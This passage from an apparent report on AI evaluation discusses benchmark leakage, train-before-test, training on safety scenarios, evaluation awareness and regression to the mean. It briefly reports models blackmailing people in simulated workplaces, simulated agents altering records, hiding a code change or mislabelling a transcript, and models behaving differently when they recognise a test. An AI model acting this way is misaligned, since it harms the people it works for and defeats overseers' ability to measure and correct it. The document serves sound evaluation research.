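2. Let it answer the test questions many times, and reward the answers that agree with its own most common answer to each question.

The second stage doesn't use the correct answers. Choosing a different question for the first stage changed the final score by less than 1 point. Wang and Heckel also ran the method on half of the test questions and then scored the models on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

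Wang and Heckel applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason. The trained versions had led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the method nearly eliminated that lead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but the original scores came from several papers, whose test settings may have differed. Developers also used reinforcement learning to produce some of the trained versions, so the method may have given the base model the same improvement instead of removing an unfair advantage. Models trained on the answers of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, so the method does not erase every difference.

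Train-before-test suits questions about ability better than questions about undesirable behaviour. If an evaluator trained an old and a new version of a model not to flatter users, the two versions might end up equally honest, but users receive the versions without that training. For questions about behaviour, changing the test is more useful than training the models.

### Leaked test items

Developers may also train a model on the test's questions and answers, either deliberately or because web pages in their training data include them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November paper from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, claims that such leakage became much worse within a month.

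The paper tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and could continue writing after its answer. Some then wrote other questions from the same test, with their answers, in the original order. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of its problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while base models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced less than 10%.

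For ERNIE and MiMo, this is strong evidence of exposure to the test. Low figures don't rule out exposure, because a model may have been trained on items that it doesn't reproduce. High figures can overstate exposure when items resemble each other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can predict the second sentence from the first.

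It is harder to say how much the leaks raised the scores. The paper's *Anti-Hack score* counts every leaked item as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. But ERNIE could probably have solved some leaked items anyway. Dividing its Anti-Hack score by the share of items that did not leak gives its accuracy on the rest:

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on other items |
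|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked items right, only 6 points more than the others. Items it did not recite may also have been in its training data, so the last column may be too high. The Anti-Hack score is a lower limit on what ERNIE can do, and the change in the ranking exaggerates the effect of the leaks.

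The claim of acceleration has much weaker support. The four base models come from different developers, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares none of them with an earlier version. The evidence of change over time comes from the Kimi models, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot and tested as agents. An AI grader found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests for nine of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, while Kimi K3 did so for one. Chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the count was 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and six for K3. This is good evidence that the newer model knows more about the hidden tests. But two versions of one model can't show an acceleration, because measuring a change in speed requires at least three points in time.

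The paper also reports a rerun of 89 familiar coding tasks with altered requirements. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell by 15.8 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 13.3. The altered tasks may simply be harder. To separate difficulty from memorisation, the evaluator would need to test models that had never seen the originals.

A private test can still leak when an evaluator runs it through a model developer's API, because the questions go to the developer's servers. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* (2026) reports an accusation that MiniMax collected the private questions of AA-Omniscience this way and trained its next model on them. The accuser altered one question so that its answer changed, and M3.1 Flash gave the old answer. But that question was among the roughly 600 public ones, so the experiment is not evidence that the other 5,400 or so leaked. An evaluator can reduce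 this risk by writing new questions for each round.

Leaks in a few parts of a large test can change a ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to rank a model first among 22. A typical model needed 16 subjects when the leaderboard used average scores, and 44.5 when it used the mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats each rival. The calculation assumes that training on a subject puts the model first in that subject and has no effect on the others.

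### Training on tests of behaviour

Anthropic has described experiments in which it trained Claude to act well in dilemmas similar to those in its own safety tests, which place a model in a simulated workplace where it could, for example, blackmail someone. The model's rate of misaligned actions fell, but its results on held-out automated audits didn't improve. We would expect this pattern if the model had practised on the kind of scenario used in the test. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

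Other training carried over better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about Claude's guiding principles and stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behaviour, although they looked nothing like the tests. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives Anthropic's figures. Training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind them lowered it to 3%. Anthropic also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice achieved the same gain as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The advice also gave better results on the held-out assessment, according to ice-ice-bear (2026), a technical blog.

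A blackmail rate near zero therefore means different things for different versions. According to ice-ice-bear, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached such a rate after training on artificial test scenarios but still misbehaved in scenarios less like them, while Opus 4.5 and later models did not. A chart of the blackmail rate would not show this difference. Developers should state in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, which tests resembled the training data. The low rates of undesirable behaviour that Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.5 card are stronger evidence when they come from tests that played no part in training.

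Models trained on identical examples can behave differently in other areas. In a deliberately simple experiment, Anthropic trained models on the same preferences about cheese but gave them different specifications of the values behind those preferences. The models showed different values in held-out areas such as art and transport. Equal scores on the trained examples would not have shown this difference.

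New scenarios can reveal failures that an old test misses. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic published further cases in which simulated agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These cases show that problems remain, but to learn whether such problems have become more or less common, an evaluator would have to run the older model versions on the new scenarios too.

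### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, or by looking for signs of recognition in its internal calculations. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more of these mentions than in earlier models, and internal signals that can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far.

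Suppose a model fails 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 5% when it does. If a is the share of test prompts that it recognises, then

measured failure rate = a × 5% + (1 − a) × 20%

When the share of test items that the model recognises as tests rises from 20% to 60% between two versions, the measured rate falls from 17% to 11%, even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. New test items would show the same fall if the model recognises them as often, which makes evaluation awareness harder to detect than leakage or practice with a format.

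Trends in awareness are uncertain as well. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, explains that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6, but that Anthropic attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals and the way the model phrases them. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, notes that comments about testing became more common with that model, while Petri audits pointed the other way. Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong. It also tested the model in internal pilots and in simulations that it thinks Opus 4.8 could not distinguish from real use.

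*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card is more reassuring than its evidence justifies, partly because of evaluation awareness. It does not claim that the model is unsafe. Realistic simulations partly address this objection, but their value depends on whether the model fails to recognise them as simulations, which is also hard to measure.

An experiment on identical prompts measures the effect of test awareness on behaviour better than a comparison of answers that mention testing with answers that don't. Models tend to mention testing in the most extreme scenarios, which may also provoke the most failures. Anthropic has repeated behavioural audits and tests of deception and sycophancy while suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested. If failures increase, awareness may have been reducing them. But any interference with a model's internal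 calculations can damage its answers, so the evaluator should also suppress an unrelated representation and compare the results.

### Training aimed at the worst scores

The effects of training can also be hard to distinguish statistically from regression to the mean. When a developer works hardest on the behaviours with the worst scores, those behaviours really do improve most. Both effects produce a negative slope when change is regressed on the baseline score.

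In the running example, noise alone gives an expected crude slope of −0.39. Suppose the developer's training lowers each behaviour's true failure rate by 0.2 points for every point in its first observed score. A behaviour that scored 30% improves by 6 points and one that scored 10% improves by 2, while the average falls from 20% to 16%. The expected crude slope is then −0.39 − 0.20 = −0.59.

Blomqvist's correction changes the crude slope of −0.59 to (1 − 0.59)/0.61 − 1 = −0.33 here, but the true slope is −0.20. The correction assumes that real change is unrelated to the error in the first score, but the developer trained hardest on behaviours whose first scores were bad partly by chance. Splitting the original prompts into two halves doesn't solve this, because the developer's decisions depended on the errors in both halves.

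If the evaluator knows that the developer used only the first scores to direct the training, subtracting the slope due to noise gives the correct result of −0.20. It is safer to rerun the old version on two new sets of prompts that the developer has not seen, and use those scores as the two baseline measurements in the split-sample method. Errors in those scores could not have influenced the training. This method shows whether the worst behaviours improved most on the test, but held-out formats are still needed to show whether the improvement extends beyond it.

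### Reliability near zero

If training succeeds in pushing all the failure rates towards zero, they also become more alike. Suppose the average falls from 20% to 2% and the standard deviation of the true rates, σ, from 5 points to 1. With 100 prompts, the error variance is 2 × 98/100 = 1.96 squared points, so δ is 1.4 points. The reliability is

λ = 1/(1 + 1.96) = 0.34

| | Before training | After training |
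|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 20% | 2% |
| σ | 5 points | 1 point |
| δ with 100 prompts | 4 points | 1.4 points |
| Reliability | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Crude slope if nothing else changes | −0.39 | −0.66 |

Each score has a smaller error than before, but the differences between behaviours have shrunk even more. A behaviour with a measured failure rate of 6% would now be expected to show about 3.4% on a retest. Between five and eight of the 40 behaviours would typically show no failures, so the ranking among them is arbitrary. An evaluator who kept using the old reliability of 0.61 would underestimate regression to the mean and might conclude that the behaviours were still converging.

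Restoring the reliability to 0.61 would take about 300 prompts per behaviour. Detecting further progress takes many more. If each version answers its own set of prompts, about 200 prompts per version are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% in 80% of attempts, but detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. A trend that flattens near zero may therefore mean that progress has stopped or that the test can no longer detect it. Harder prompts can restore the spread, but the evaluator has to run the old versions on them too.

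### Comparing trained and held-out gains

An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain is specific to the trained test by running both versions on a held-out test too:

excess gain = (old rate − new rate on trained items) − (old rate − new rate on held-out items)

This is a difference-in-differences estimate that compares tests instead of groups. An excess of zero means the whole gain carried over to the held-out test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results on MMLU allow a similar calculation with accuracy instead of failure rates. The newer models led by about 7 points on multiple choice but by less than 1 point with cloze scoring, so at least 6 points of their lead were specific to the multiple-choice format.

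Evaluators can separate the possible causes by using several held-out tests. Suppose an old version fails 20% of the time on each of the four tests below, and each version answers 4,000 prompts per test. The last test consists of tasks copied from real use, which the model can't distinguish from its normal work.

| Test | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained items | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
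| New items, same format | 20% | 9% | 11 |
| New items, new format | 20% | 14% | 6 |
| Tasks from real use | 20% | 16% | 4 |

The gain is 14 points on trained items but 3 points smaller on new ones, which suggests leakage or memorisation. It falls by another 5 points in the new format, which suggests practice with the old format. It falls by 2 more in ordinary use, possibly because the model recognises tests, leaving a gain of only 4 points.

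These differences have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.2 points if the prompts are independent, so the 2-point difference for recognising tests could be due to chance. With 100 prompts per test for a single behaviour, the standard errors would be about 7 points, too large to detect any of the three differences. Giving both versions the same prompts makes the estimates more precise.

The calculation assumes that a real improvement would lower the failure rate by the same number of points on every test. If the held-out tasks are harder to improve on, the calculation will overstate the excess gain. An evaluator can check the assumption using versions from before the developer began training on the test. If it holds, their gains should be about equal on all four tests. Different starting rates also distort the excess gain, because the same proportional improvement is larger in points on a test with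 a higher starting rate.

The held-out tests must also have no influence on the developer's decisions. If the developer trains on material similar to those tests, this will inflate both gains and make the excess gain too small. If the developer tries several candidates and releases the one with the best held-out score, the held-out gain will be too large because of the winner's curse. If the developer picked the trained items because the old version failed them, regression to the mean will inflate the excess gain unless the evaluator reruns the old version first.
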